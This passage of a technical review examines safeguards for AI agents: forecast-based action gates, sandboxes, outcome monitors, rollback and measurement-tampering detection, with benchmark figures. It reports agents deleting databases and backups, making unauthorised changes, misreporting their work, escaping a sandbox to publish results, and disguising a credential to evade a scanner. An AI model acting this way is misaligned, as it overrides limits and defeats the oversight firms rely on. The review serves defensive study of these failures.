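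Rare disasters remain hard to detect even with the right variables. Suppose the tested agent deletes the database once in a million actions and the new agent once in 100,000. A training round of 100,000 simulated actions would contain about one deletion by the new agent and usually none by the tested agent, which gives the discriminator little to learn from. Yet 50 copies of the new agent, each taking 20 actions a day, would cause about 2.5 deletions in 250 working days.

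The firm could start many simulated runs of both agents at the deletion prompt, then weight those runs down to match how rarely the prompt appears in real work. This would show a tenfold increase clearly, but only for a prompt the firm already knows is dangerous.

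## Checking a proposed action against predicted consequences before it runs

Training under a limit can make harmful actions rarer, but the agent may still propose one. A gate can then block the action before it runs, based on a forecast of its consequences. In tests published in 2026, gates often reduced rule violations, but some also kept agents from finishing their work. It is unclear how much of the reduction came from the forecasts.

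### One action through the gate

Suppose the office agent has written a report on delivery times for the firm's website. The firm lets it publish totals but not personal details, and the draft still has an appendix with the names and email addresses of 1,200 customers. Zhao and colleagues use a similar case to explain how a binding gate works:

1. The agent proposes to publish the draft. The live website has not changed yet.
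2. The gate sends the proposal to a world model, along with the task, the history so far and the firm's rules. The world model forecasts that the customers' details would become public.
3. A rule turns the forecast into a decision. It might block any action with a risk score above 0.7, for example.
4. The agent receives the gate's objection and revises its proposal.
5. The gate treats the revision as a new action and checks it from the start.

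The loop ends when the gate admits an action or the agent runs out of attempts. The firm has to decide beforehand what happens if the attempts run out or the world model returns no prediction. For an action as hard to undo as publishing, the safe choice is to block it and call a person.

The new check matters because a revision can fix one fault and add another. The agent might delete the appendix and then propose to publish the report by making its whole project folder public, which would expose 300 internal files.

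The gate can also block an unsafe action and then allow it when the agent proposes it again. In one run that Zhao and colleagues recorded, an agent in a simulated household had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip, but the simulator did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the strip was still on, but the world model rated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The gate allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check.

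### Prohibited outcomes and distance from a baseline

Most of these gates compare the forecast with a list of prohibited outcomes or a learned idea of what is unsafe, rather than with a baseline. LawZero's proposed guardrail is an exception because it compares answering with abstaining.

A true distance check needs two forecasts, one for the proposed action and one for the baseline. The table shows both forecasts for the report, with doing nothing as the baseline.

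| Forecast for the next day | Do nothing | Publish the draft | Make the folder public | Publish only the corrected report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers whose details are public | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal files that are public | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Reports that are public | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A rule against publishing personal details blocks the draft, but it allows the agent to make the folder public if the 300 files are price calculations and contracts without such details. A distance check would detect 300 more public files than in the baseline, even without a rule against publishing them, as long as the number of public files is one of its variables. The firm asked for one public report, so it exempts that change from the check.

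The second forecast requires more computation. The firm still needs a list of outcomes that are never acceptable, because a distance check allows any harm the baseline already causes.

### SafePred's written forecasts

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a general language model as the world model for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The paper starts with an observed case in which an agent setting up a Python project tried to change the computer's system-wide Python version. The change would let the project run, but other software depends on the old version, and repairing the damage could mean reinstalling the system.

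For each proposed action, SafePred's world model receives a text description of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies. It predicts what will change on the screen in the short term, and whether in the long term the action will help the task, block later steps or do something irreversible. It then lists the policies the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns these into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent gets an explanation and advice, and revises both its plan and its action. SafePred does not simulate the later steps one by one, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable on a changing screen.

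With GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised the share of runs that complied with its policies from 87% to 99% on 100 tasks from the benchmark OS-Harm, and raised task success from 22% to 35%. On WASP, where web pages contain planted instructions meant to hijack the agent, compliance rose from 55% to 98% and success from 63% to 98%. Blocking actions alone would be unlikely to raise success this much, but SafePred also requires every action to serve the task, so it corrects an agent that repeats itself or follows a planted instruction.

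The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm is thin, because the measured benefit comes from only three tasks. Chen and colleagues selected 44 OS-Harm tasks for their long-term risks, such as insecure code or passwords stored as plain text. The agent complied with policy in 41 of them without SafePred, in all 44 with it, and in 41 when SafePred ran without its long-term forecast.

Chen and colleagues took the policies from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so the gate's policies already covered the kinds of harm being tested. A firm would have to write its own policies. Chen and colleagues also found that SafePred sometimes classified a malicious instruction on the screen as an ordinary warning, and they attribute such failures partly to unclear policies.

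On OS-Harm, SafePred nearly doubled the tokens used per task, from 133,000 to 248,000, and tripled the running time. A smaller world model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 1,500 forecasts from larger models, reached 94% compliance but raised task success only to 23%. Those forecasts also came from OS-Harm, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

### DreamGuard's learned risk score

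Written forecasts can take several seconds per action. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a small network that outputs only risk scores. A language model, which is left unchanged, first converts the task, the observation and the proposed action into lists of 2,560 numbers. The small network keeps a fixed-size summary of the run, predicts what that summary would be after the proposed action, and computes two scores from the prediction.

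The gate gives each proposed action two scores, one for harm from the action itself and one for signs that the run is heading towards harm. Lin and colleagues trained the second score with a target of 1 for the last step before a harmful action, 0.51 for the step before that, and 0.26 for the one before that. The gate averages this second score over recent steps so that several weak signs can add up. It blocks an action if the first score is too high and puts it on hold if the average is too high.

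They set both thresholds using safe runs, as a firm can set a loss budget from approved jobs, but rank the runs by the highest score in each. With 99 safe runs, setting the threshold at the 95th-lowest of these scores gives a new safe run at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

This holds only if the new runs resemble the approved ones. Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on one benchmark, SafetyDrift, where risk builds up over several steps. They then used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, and tested SafePred on all four.

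| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs flagged | DreamGuard: safe runs flagged | SafePred: unsafe runs flagged | SafePred: safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard's false alarms were eight times as common on AgentDojo as on SafetyDrift, so a firm should recalibrate the thresholds on its own tasks. DreamGuard took 25 milliseconds per check on average, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred.

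SafePred did far worse here than in its developers' own tests. The two tests measured different things: Lin and colleagues recorded which runs a gate flagged, while Chen and colleagues let the agent revise its actions and judged what it finally did. Each team also had its own system to promote. A firm can't tell from either result how well SafePred would work with the firm's own policies.

Lin and colleagues also ran a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, on 48 unsafe cases and 52 harmless ones. Without a guard, the agent stayed safe in 9 of the unsafe cases and completed 49 of the harmless tasks. With DreamGuard, it stayed safe in 35 and completed 47. TS-Guard, the best guard without forecasting, judges the action and the run so far. With it, the agent stayed safe in 32 cases, three fewer than with DreamGuard, and completed the same number of harmless tasks.

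The prediction step mainly reduced false alarms. When Lin and colleagues removed it and scored the current summary instead, DreamGuard flagged about as many unsafe runs on ASSE-Security (76%, down from 77%), but the share of safe runs it flagged rose from 10% to 25%.

DreamGuard can't propose a safer action, and its forecast is a list of numbers that nobody can interpret, so the firm can't tell whether the loss would be one record or 20,000. The firm could compare the risk scores of an action and a baseline, but not the files or records that each would affect.

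### Four other designs

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts the gate on the server that supplies the agent's tools. The gate predicts the state a tool call would lead to and blocks the call if that state is unsafe. If the state is safe but would allow serious harm at the next step, the gate removes the dangerous tools before the agent chooses again. For example, an agent that has gained administrator access would no longer have the tool for switching off the firewall.

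On the ToolEmu benchmark, SafeMCP raised GPT-4o's safety score from 0.42 to 0.99 and lowered its score for useful work from 0.25 to 0.22. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 0.63 to 0.94 and useful work fell from 0.54 to 0.42. SafeMCP's training data used tools from ToolEmu, so the test doesn't measure how well SafeMCP would handle unfamiliar tools.

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to summarise what would happen next and then judge whether the run was safe. Training rewarded each summary for matching what actually happened and for leading to the right judgement. With this model as a guard, attacks succeeded or the agent behaved unsafely in 7% of cases on average across four benchmarks, compared with 40% without a guard and 23% with six other defences. On AgentDojo, the agent completed as many harmless tasks with the guard as without it.

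They also tested whether the summaries helped. The average rate of successful attacks on three of the benchmarks was 7.2%. It rose to 12.3% when the model judged without a summary and fell to 5.2% when the model received a summary of the true future. This is the best evidence among these systems that the content of a forecast matters. But the model had learned to judge with a summary, so part of the rise may come from the unfamiliar format.

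*SeerGuard* (2026) describes a gate for agents that operate a phone. The gate first screens the user's instruction for malicious intent, then forecasts the consequence of each proposed action. The first check can stop an openly harmful request without any forecast.

An earlier system, *ProbGuard* (2025), first published as Pro2Guard, sorts situations into a small set of states and estimates how often an agent moves from each state to the others. Suppose that whenever the office agent has an unredacted draft open, it removes the customers' details next in 70% of cases, keeps editing in 20% and publishes in 10%. The chance that it eventually publishes the details is then 0.10/(1 − 0.20), or 12.5%. The firm could compare this figure with a baseline's. *ProbGuard* reports improved safety for simulated robots and self-driving cars while preserving task performance. But the estimates describe past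 behaviour, so the firm would have to redo them after every update to the agent.

### What a binding gate changed for four agents

Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of the same agents rather than building a new gate. One version had no forecasts, one could request forecasts and ignore them, and one had a binding gate. Each agent's language model also served as its world model and made forecasts the same way SafePred does. They tested the agents on HarnessAudit, which covers digital work under rules about tools and data, and IS-Bench, which covers simulated household tasks.

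The table shows each agent's results without forecasts and with the binding gate. Safety adherence and task completion are scores from 0 to 100. A confirmed safe success is a run that finished its task and passed every safety check.

| Agent | Safety adherence, digital work | Task completion, digital work | Confirmed safe successes, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
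| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

In digital work, the gate raised safety adherence for all four agents, though GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed less. In household tasks, it raised only Gemini's rate of confirmed safe successes.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. In household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of confirmed safe successes fell by 5.5 points when it could request forecasts, even though it never requested one. GLM's fall of 7.1 points under the binding gate is not much larger, so it may also be due to chance. In digital work, Qwen scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three sets of runs without forecasts, so Gemini's gain of 2.7 points could be noise too. The gains of 8.3 points for Qwen and 10.1 for GLM are much larger than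 that 2-point spread.

The binding gate used 6.3 times as many tokens per task as the unguarded agent in digital work and 3.2 times as many in household tasks. Each check repeats the history and the rules, and every blocked action leads to another proposal and another check.

The gain also depended on which model made the forecasts. Qwen's safety adherence rose by 8.3 points with its own forecasts, but by only 2.7 with Gemini's and 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. A separate world model may not share the agent's errors, but this doesn't help if its forecasts are worse.

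### Why optional forecasts did little

When forecasts were optional, safety adherence in digital work fell for Qwen and GLM, rose slightly for GPT-5.6-Terra and hardly changed for Gemini. The agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of digital runs and in at most 16% of household runs. In digital work, they changed their next action after about nine in ten forecasts. By the study's measure, at most a fifth of those changes replaced an unsafe action with a safe one.

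*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports the same reluctance and finds that it increases with a model's size or capability. Agents that did use a world model often misused it. Some generated only one possible future, and others trusted their own reasoning over the simulation or did not compare the alternatives.

Zhao and colleagues also found agents using a forecast to confirm a decision they had already made. In one run, an agent had prepared a compliance report and requested a forecast before filing it. The world model found no private data in the report and predicted no violation. The agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded an access-rule violation that the world model had not predicted.

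### Risks that forecasts miss further ahead

*Accuracy* is the share of all actions that a forecaster classifies correctly, and *recall* is the share of risky actions that it catches. Accuracy can stay high even when recall falls sharply. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and a forecaster raises no false alarms. If it catches 40 of the 50, its recall is 80% and its accuracy is 99%. If it catches only 10, its recall falls to 20%, but its accuracy is still 96%.

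Zhao and colleagues found this pattern when they tested seven models on recorded runs. The models predicted whether the proposed action or one of the next few actions would be risky, up to the sixth action in digital work and the third in household tasks. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action while accuracy stayed fairly steady. They also became worse at identifying the rule that an action would break. But recall stayed fairly stable for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, when it judged later actions directly instead of simulating the steps between.

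Part of this decline comes from not knowing what the agent will do next. While the office agent is still drafting its report, a forecaster has to guess whether the agent will remove the appendix. Once the agent proposes to publish, the gate can check the draft. Xiong and colleagues found a similar effect with their guard. On three benchmarks, attacks succeeded in 28% of cases when the guard was given only the first quarter of each run, and in 7% when it was given the whole run.

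The firm should therefore check an action immediately before any step it can't undo, even if an earlier forecast found no risk. It needs long forecasts mainly for harm that follows without further action by the agent, such as the emergency rule deleting the backups.

### Scrambled forecasts

To test whether agents used the content of the forecasts, Zhao and colleagues altered it in five ways while keeping the binding gate. Four of the alterations removed, replaced or damaged the explanation given to the agent but left the verdict on the action intact. When irrelevant text replaced the explanation, Qwen's safety adherence was 88.6, 3.5 points higher than with normal forecasts, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9.

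Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist under corrupted forecasts. But the gate still blocked actions based on the original verdict, so the result doesn't show that the forecasts were useless. For Qwen, the explanation seems to have done more to help the agent finish its work than to prevent violations. Gemini did worse on both measures with three of the four alterations.

In the fifth alteration they also reversed the verdict, so that the gate blocked actions it had predicted to be safe and allowed those it had predicted to be risky. Qwen's safety adherence rose to 90.1, but its task completion fell to 13.7. Gemini's scores were 100 and 4.7. Safety scores were high because a reversed gate blocks most ordinary work, which leaves the agent few chances to break rules. A high safety score is therefore evidence of good forecasts only if the agent also completes its tasks.

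### Running the action in a sandbox

A gate can also run the action in a *sandbox*, a separate copy of the current state, and check the result before allowing the action on the live system. This replaces the forecast with an observation. The office firm could run a clean-up script on a copy of its server and count the customer records afterwards. If the count drops from 20,000 to zero, the gate can block the script even if a language model would have misread it.

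Zhao and colleagues compared sandbox results with ordinary forecasts in digital work. With sandbox results, Gemini's safety adherence rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and its task completion rose slightly. Safety adherence for Qwen and GLM changed by no more than a point.

Violations remained in all three cases, although the gate had checked each action individually. A sandbox shows only the immediate effects of one action, so it can't show what the agent will do afterwards or detect a harm that no written check covers.

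A copy of the server also leaves out much of the world. It can show which files would become public, but not how a customer would react to an email. The emergency rule would not delete any backups in the copy unless the firm ran the copy's clock forward to Thursday. The firm also has to remove working passwords and access keys from the copy, because with a valid key, a call like the one at PocketOS would reach the live system even from a sandbox.

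### Testing a gate before relying on it

These results suggest what a firm should measure, using recorded jobs and a copy of its server.

A firm testing a gate should report recall separately for each number of steps ahead, along with the number of harmful cases behind each figure. If the gate catches 7 of 10 harmful actions, its true recall could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. If it catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. Real work will rarely produce 100 harmful actions, so the firm has to write most of the test cases itself.

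Evaluations should report task completion and the share of runs that are both complete and safe alongside every safety score, because the reversed gate would have looked excellent on safety adherence alone.

The firm also needs a control run that shuffles the forecasts and their verdicts among the actions, so that the gate blocks about as often as before but at the wrong times. If violations fall as much as with the real forecasts, the gate works by slowing the agent down and the forecasts add nothing. A second control should keep the correct verdicts and scramble only the explanations, as Zhao and colleagues did, to show whether the agent uses the explanations.

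Several runs without any gate would show how much the scores vary by chance. The comparison should also include a guard that uses less compute by judging only the action and the run so far, since such a guard did almost as well as DreamGuard in DreamGuard's live test.

### How many alarms are real

Even a gate that catches most harmful actions raises mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. The firm's 50 agents together take 1,000 actions a day, or 10,000 in ten working days. Suppose 10 of these are harmful, and the gate catches 70% of them but wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless actions. It would then block 7 harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones.

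| | Gate blocks | Gate admits |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 7 | 3 |
| Harmless actions | about 200 | about 9,790 |

Only 7 of about 207 alarms are real, or one in 30. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, checking them all takes about 17 hours. The gate is 98% accurate, but a gate that never blocks anything would be 99.9% accurate. False-alarm rates can also be higher than the one assumed here. When Chen and colleagues had SafePred label single steps on WASP, it marked 4.5% of the safe ones as unsafe, which would mean about 450 false alarms in this example.

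If the agent revises its own proposals, a person doesn't have to read every alarm, but the agent gets more chances to pass the check. If the check catches 70% of harmful proposals and its errors are independent, at least one of three harmful proposals will get through 66% of the time.

The firm can reduce the false alarms by checking fewer actions. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 actions can delete, publish or send anything, and all ten harmful actions are among them. If the gate checks only those 500, it raises about 10 false alarms and catches the same 7 harmful actions. A person could read all 17 alarms in an hour and a half, but the other three harmful actions would still get through.

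## Observing what an action changed after it has run

When a gate allows a harmful action, an *outcome monitor* may still limit the damage. It compares the system before and after the action, so it doesn't need to predict the effects it observes. But it has to check the parts of the system that the action damaged, and soon enough for the firm to reverse the damage or stop it from spreading.

### An update that should change 40 rows

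Suppose 40 customers received their parcels late, and the firm tells its office agent to give them a 10% discount. The agent writes a database update, but the update's condition matches everyone served by the same depot. That is 4,000 of the firm's 20,000 customers, each with one row in the database. An outcome monitor could handle the update like this:

1. Save every customer's current discount in a place the agent can't change.
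2. Run the update on a small part of the database, such as 200 customers picked at random.
3. List the differences.
4. Compare them with the changes that the world model predicted and with those the firm permits.
5. Continue, stop, or reverse the change.

A correct update would change 0.4 rows in the sample on average, and the faulty one would change about 40. If the monitor stops the update when five or more sampled rows change, it will interrupt a correct update about once in 20,000 times and practically never miss this fault. It then has to restore about 40 discounts instead of 4,000.

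A small trial finds widespread mistakes but can miss rare ones. If the update changed the right 40 rows and 20 wrong ones, the sample would have only an 18% chance of including any of the 20. The monitor therefore has to check again after the full run. Many databases allow this check inside a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database can cancel together until someone *commits* them, making them final. The table shows the faulty update just before the commit.

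| Variable | Predicted | Permitted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers whose discount changed | 40 | The 40 on the list | 4,000 |
| Other customer details changed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer records deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discount emails waiting to go out | 40 | The 40 on the list | 4,000 |

The monitor cancels the transaction and the waiting emails. The firm lists the permitted customers instead of setting a number, because an update to 40 wrong customers would pass a check that only counted customers. It needs the permitted column as well as the predicted one because, if the world model had correctly predicted 4,000 changes, the observation would match the prediction even though the update was wrong.

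If staff edit 12 discounts in the database by hand while the agent's update is running, comparing its contents before and after would wrongly count those edits as the agent's. Using the starting state as a baseline has the same fault. To leave out other people's edits, the monitor can list only the changes made inside the agent's transaction, or use a log that records who made each change.

### What the gap reveals about the world model

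The gap between 40 and 4,000 is also evidence about the world model's accuracy. If the firm records the predicted and observed changes for every action, it can see which kinds of command the model gets wrong.

These records cover only actions that were allowed to run, so they can't show how many blocked actions were harmless. But they contain the errors that matter most for safety, the underestimates that let harmful actions pass. If the gaps between predicted and observed effects grow after an update to the agent while the world model stays the same, the agent may have learned to find the model's mistakes, or it may just be doing new kinds of jobs. In either case, the firm can retrain the world model on the failures and have a person approve similar commands in the meantime.

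### Scoring agents by what they changed

An agent's own report is a poor substitute for comparing the system's state before and after the agent acts. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small open models tasks with hidden hazards on nine database systems, and scored each run by how the database's state had changed. In at least a fifth of the damaging runs, the agent gave no usable description of what it had done, usually because it had used up its turns before writing a report. When agents did write reports, they missed or denied the change in at least 4% of them. Larger commercial agents may report more reliably, but the study didn't test any.

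Other benchmarks also score agents by the state they leave behind. *Agent-Diff* (2026) copies the tables of a simulated business service before and after each task, then compares the added, deleted and modified rows with the expected ones. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final records in 507 business cases with a correct final state, so an agent fails if it creates a duplicate refund ticket or changes an unrelated object. In 30 of those cases, the benchmark also checks the wording of the agent's final reply, because the database doesn't contain everything needed to judge the result.

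Checking only whether the agent reached its goal would miss unauthorised changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and specified which changes the user had authorised. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. In one example, an agent asked to cancel a single meeting cancels the whole series.

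The 12.8% figure overstates how often a completed job hides an unauthorised change, because it includes 45 tasks where the request was deliberately ambiguous and the agent was supposed to ask a question first. Many runs of those tasks had no real goal to miss. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal also made an unauthorised change. The benchmark doesn't measure how much harm these changes would cause.

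### Reversing a change

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that people can often judge the result of an agent's action more easily than the code it proposes to run. Their design lets the agent act first, as long as the user can undo the action or limit the possible damage. For actions that can't be undone, it restricts the agent's access, for example by letting it read emails but not send them.

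GoEX offers two ways to undo a database change. It can hold the transaction open until the user accepts the result, which guarantees a clean reversal but can make other users wait. Or it can commit immediately and have the language model write an undo command, which may be wrong. For example, if 300 of the 4,000 customers already had a 15% discount, an undo command that sets everyone's discount to zero would take theirs away.

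The monitor therefore has to save the old values before the update runs. *CoAgent* (2026) gives every tool a preparation step that saves whatever is needed to undo the tool's action. For a command that deletes a database, this means copying the whole database first.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a whole task. The agent works on a shadow copy of the files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. The system then checks all the changes and messages together, and either releases or discards them. In one test, a clean-up command stayed inside a folder the agent was allowed to use, but it would have deleted more files than the policy permitted. Cordon discarded the deletions before they reached the real folder.

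In 45 test workflows that the researchers built themselves, an unprotected agent carried out the risky effect every time. Defences modelled on existing ones stopped the effect in time in 14 workflows, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. Cordon's guarantees cover only the effects it can observe. In 15 separate trials of its rollback, the median reversal took 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume every time. Restoring the files with the version-control program Git left a median of 73 differences, and the agent could never resume. With Cordon, tasks took 23% longer on average, including waiting time, when every request for approval was granted.

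*POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a system that commits or reverses each group of actions according to a single severity score. This is close to a limit on observed consequences. Most work on agents has no such mechanism. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works.

### What a database can restore

How much a firm can recover also depends on the database it uses. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, agents destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 runs on Cassandra, whose automatic snapshots could restore the records every time. On ClickHouse, the built-in undo reduced the number of runs with a loss from 68 to 17. MySQL and SQLite had no working undo in the default test setup, and about 15% of runs ended in permanent loss. More than half of the permanent losses across all nine systems affected only a backup copy of the orders,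 so the agents were less destructive than these figures suggest.

The researchers also used a script to apply about 20 typical mistakes to each of four databases. Backups set up according to the makers' instructions reduced the permanent losses from 68 to none. The test was easy because nobody had made legitimate changes between the backup and the mistake.

Two findings show that transactions and backups don't always undo an action. MySQL commits automatically before it deletes a table, so an open transaction doesn't protect the table, whereas PostgreSQL can cancel the deletion. When one mistake created a new administrator account on MySQL, restoring the application's data left the account in place. A firm should therefore test whether it can undo each kind of command, and compare access rights as well as records after a restore.

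The copy must also be out of the agent's reach. Kaya and colleagues report that the agent at PocketOS deleted the backups along with the database, and that the provider later recovered the data from its own backups. The provider then changed its system to delay deletions, which gives a monitor time to act.

### When nobody knows whether the action ran

Sometimes an action succeeds but its confirmation gets lost. Suppose the office agent pays for a $1,200 subscription and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent retries the payment, the firm pays twice.

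In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this with two small Llama models on 12 workflows. Without a fault, the agents succeeded in 84% of trials. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 47% of the trials that they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In a variant where each request carried a unique key, the three services that recognised such keys produced no duplicates, but most of the other services ignored the keys and still produced duplicates. A monitor can help by checking whether the payment exists before the agent tries again.

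Restoring the agent itself can cause the same problem. If the firm returns the agent to a checkpoint saved before the payment, the agent has no record of paying. *ACRFence* (2026) found that restored agents issue commands that differ from the originals, so the usual duplicate checks miss them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which rolling agents back led to a double payment. The firm must therefore preserve the record of what has already been sent when it restores the agent.

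### Effects that are permanent, late or unrecorded

Rolling back an action cannot make people forget what they have read. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives an example from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The company had told an internal model to post its results only to Slack, but the model got around its sandbox restrictions and published them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later records cite it.

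Actions that cannot be undone have to be checked before release. *CoAgent* marks external mail and payments as unrecoverable and holds them back until the work they could conflict with is final. A firm sending 40 discount emails can also limit the damage by sending two first and waiting for a reply, though those two customers will already have read theirs.

Other effects can be reversed only for a limited time. By default, ClickHouse lets users recover a table for 480 seconds after deleting it, so a monitor that checks every ten minutes could be too late. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every service include in each response whether the caller can undo the action and, if so, until when. If one service calls others, the earliest deadline applies to the whole chain.

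Even without a deadline, waiting makes a change harder to reverse. Suppose the firm takes 300 orders a day and discovers the wrong discounts after three days. Restoring the whole database from a backup made before the update would erase 900 orders. Restoring only the saved discounts would keep the orders, but some customers would already have paid the lower price.

A monitor that checks for changes right after an action can miss damage that happens later. If the agent sets a rule on Monday that deletes old orders on Thursday, comparing the orders before and after the action on Monday shows nothing wrong. The monitor can detect the new rule if it compares settings as well as data, as the scorer used by Kaya and colleagues does, but it still has to predict what the rule will delete.

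Effects that leave no record are the hardest to catch. If the agent copies 1,200 customers' addresses to an outside service, the customer database doesn't change, so the monitor would need a log of outgoing traffic to detect the leak. Kaya and colleagues had planned to score leaks of protected records but didn't implement this. *Agent-Diff* excludes side effects such as notifications as irrelevant to its scoring, though they would matter to the people who receive them. An outcome monitor therefore depends on the choice of variables as much as a forecast does.

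### Changing the measurement instead of the outcome

If the firm trains its agent with a penalty on the number of changed rows that the monitor reports, the agent could reduce the penalty by changing fewer rows or by making the monitor report fewer. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies the second possibility, in which a system manipulates several measurements to create the illusion of a good result.

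One of the four datasets consists of short programs in which a robber may take a diamond from a vault. Three measurements check for the diamond by its shine, hardness and name. In some programs all three indicate that the diamond is present although it is gone, for instance because a hard rock has replaced it and other code has altered the shine and name readings.

A detector must tell these cases from the genuine ones. It can learn from a *trusted* set of simple programs in which the measurements are always correct, and an *untrusted* set in which they may be false, though it is not told which measurements are false. For the office firm, the trusted set might be jobs by the tested agent that staff have checked by hand, and the untrusted set would be jobs by the newly trained agent. But the detector may learn only to predict whether all three readings will be positive, because in the trusted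 set they are all positive exactly when the diamond is there.

Roger and colleagues' detection methods did better than simple ones on most of the datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance. The researchers put the false readings into the data themselves instead of training a system to tamper, so their results don't show how often training would lead to tampering.

OpenAI's post describes a related case from real use. After a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, the model disguised the credential so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and stated this purpose in its reasoning. The model evaded a check on its actions rather than falsifying a measured outcome. But a system that can find what one check misses might also find what an outcome monitor misses, especially if training rewards it for good readings from that monitor.

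The firm can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor's readings out of the agent's reward and its records out of the agent's reach. Using several measurements, such as a count in the live database, a comparison with a separate copy, and a phone call to a customer, also helps if the agent can't alter them all in the same way. The firm should also have staff check some jobs by hand. If the readings were false in 2% of jobs, checking 100 jobs at random would have an 87% chance of revealing at least one false reading.

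### OpenAI's monitor for sequences of actions

The model in both incidents was built to work on its own for long periods. Each step in such a session can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, trained it further, and added a monitor that reviews the entire sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

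To test the new safeguards, the company replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the missed ones were all of low severity. It also says it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access. It doesn't give the number of situations, the share of actions caught or the rate of false alarms, though it describes the first version as deliberately conservative and says it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. The situations came from known failures, so the test can't show how well the monitor would recognise new ones.

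One of the missed actions shows why a firm shouldn't judge a session by its outcome alone. After its commands stopped responding, the model issued one that would have ended every process it was allowed to end on the machine. It timed out before taking effect. Comparing the machine before and after would have shown no change, although the next attempt might have succeeded.

The discount update has the opposite problem. The agent reads the list of late parcels, writes an update and reports that it has finished. No step bypasses a constraint, so nothing would trigger a monitor that checks for evasion to pause the session. Only the count of changed rows shows that something went wrong. OpenAI writes that overseers should ask what outcome a sequence of actions is leading to, but its post doesn't describe comparing the affected systems with what the user permitted. The firm could add that comparison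 by giving the sequence monitor the list of observed differences after every step that writes or sends anything.
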